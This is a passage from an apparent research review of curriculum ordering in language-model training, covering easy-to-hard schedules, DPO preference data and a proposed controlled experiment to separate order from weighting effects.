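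In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which a curriculum should have a good chance of helping. They generated arithmetic and logic problems in which harder versions combine the same rules more times, so they knew each problem's difficulty and correct answer. They compared shuffled training with four schedules, two from easy to hard and two from hard to easy. In each direction, one schedule used a single level of difficulty at a time and the other kept a range of levels. Every schedule had the same number of training updates, and the tests included problems harder than any in training.

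No schedule had a consistent advantage, whether the models learned from worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. For example, after reinforcement learning on problems with one to five steps, Llama3.2-1B solved 60% of ten-step problems with shuffled training and 63% with easy-to-hard order. Llama3.2-3B solved 94% either way. For models of this size, these results count against the common argument for curricula, that a model should learn basic skills before combining them. Easy-to-hard order could still speed up early learning, since Mordig and colleagues compared final performance after a fixed number of updates.

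The study can't settle the question for preference data, because its problems have no near-ties and no wrong labels. A DPO curriculum could still help by teaching the model the right general direction before it trains on unreliable labels. Curricula can also help when a model must reach a goal far from its starting point. *To Go Far, Go Together* uses a curriculum over users' reward models, and average satisfaction fell from 0.365 to 0.208 when the method no longer limited its next target to users within reach. That limit affects which goal the model trains on next, whereas sorting a fixed set of pairs changes only the order in which the model sees them.

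### An experiment that would isolate order

A cleaner DPO experiment would use the same pairs in every run, each exactly once, with a fixed reference model and a constant learning rate. All runs would finish with the same short training phase on new, shuffled pairs, so that none ended on unusually easy or hard data. The researchers would evaluate only the final checkpoint. Five kinds of run could distinguish between the main explanations.

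| Run | Difference from the shuffled run |
|---|---|
| Shuffled, all pairs | – |
| Easy to hard | Order |
| Hard to easy | Order, in the opposite direction |
| Shuffled, with less weight on hard pairs | Weight |
| Shuffled, without the hard pairs | Exclusion |

The fourth run would give hard pairs the same reduced weight that they get from a falling learning rate in a normal curriculum. If this run did as well as published curricula while the two sorted runs did no better than the shuffled one, the earlier gains would have come from weighting. If the easy-to-hard run beat both the shuffled and reversed runs, order itself would matter.

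The researchers should repeat the experiment with two measures of difficulty, an absolute score gap and validation loss. People or a model unrelated to the difficulty scorer should judge the results. The judges would need to compare responses to about 4,900 prompts to detect a true win rate of 52% for one model over another with 80% power. Each kind of run would also need several random seeds.
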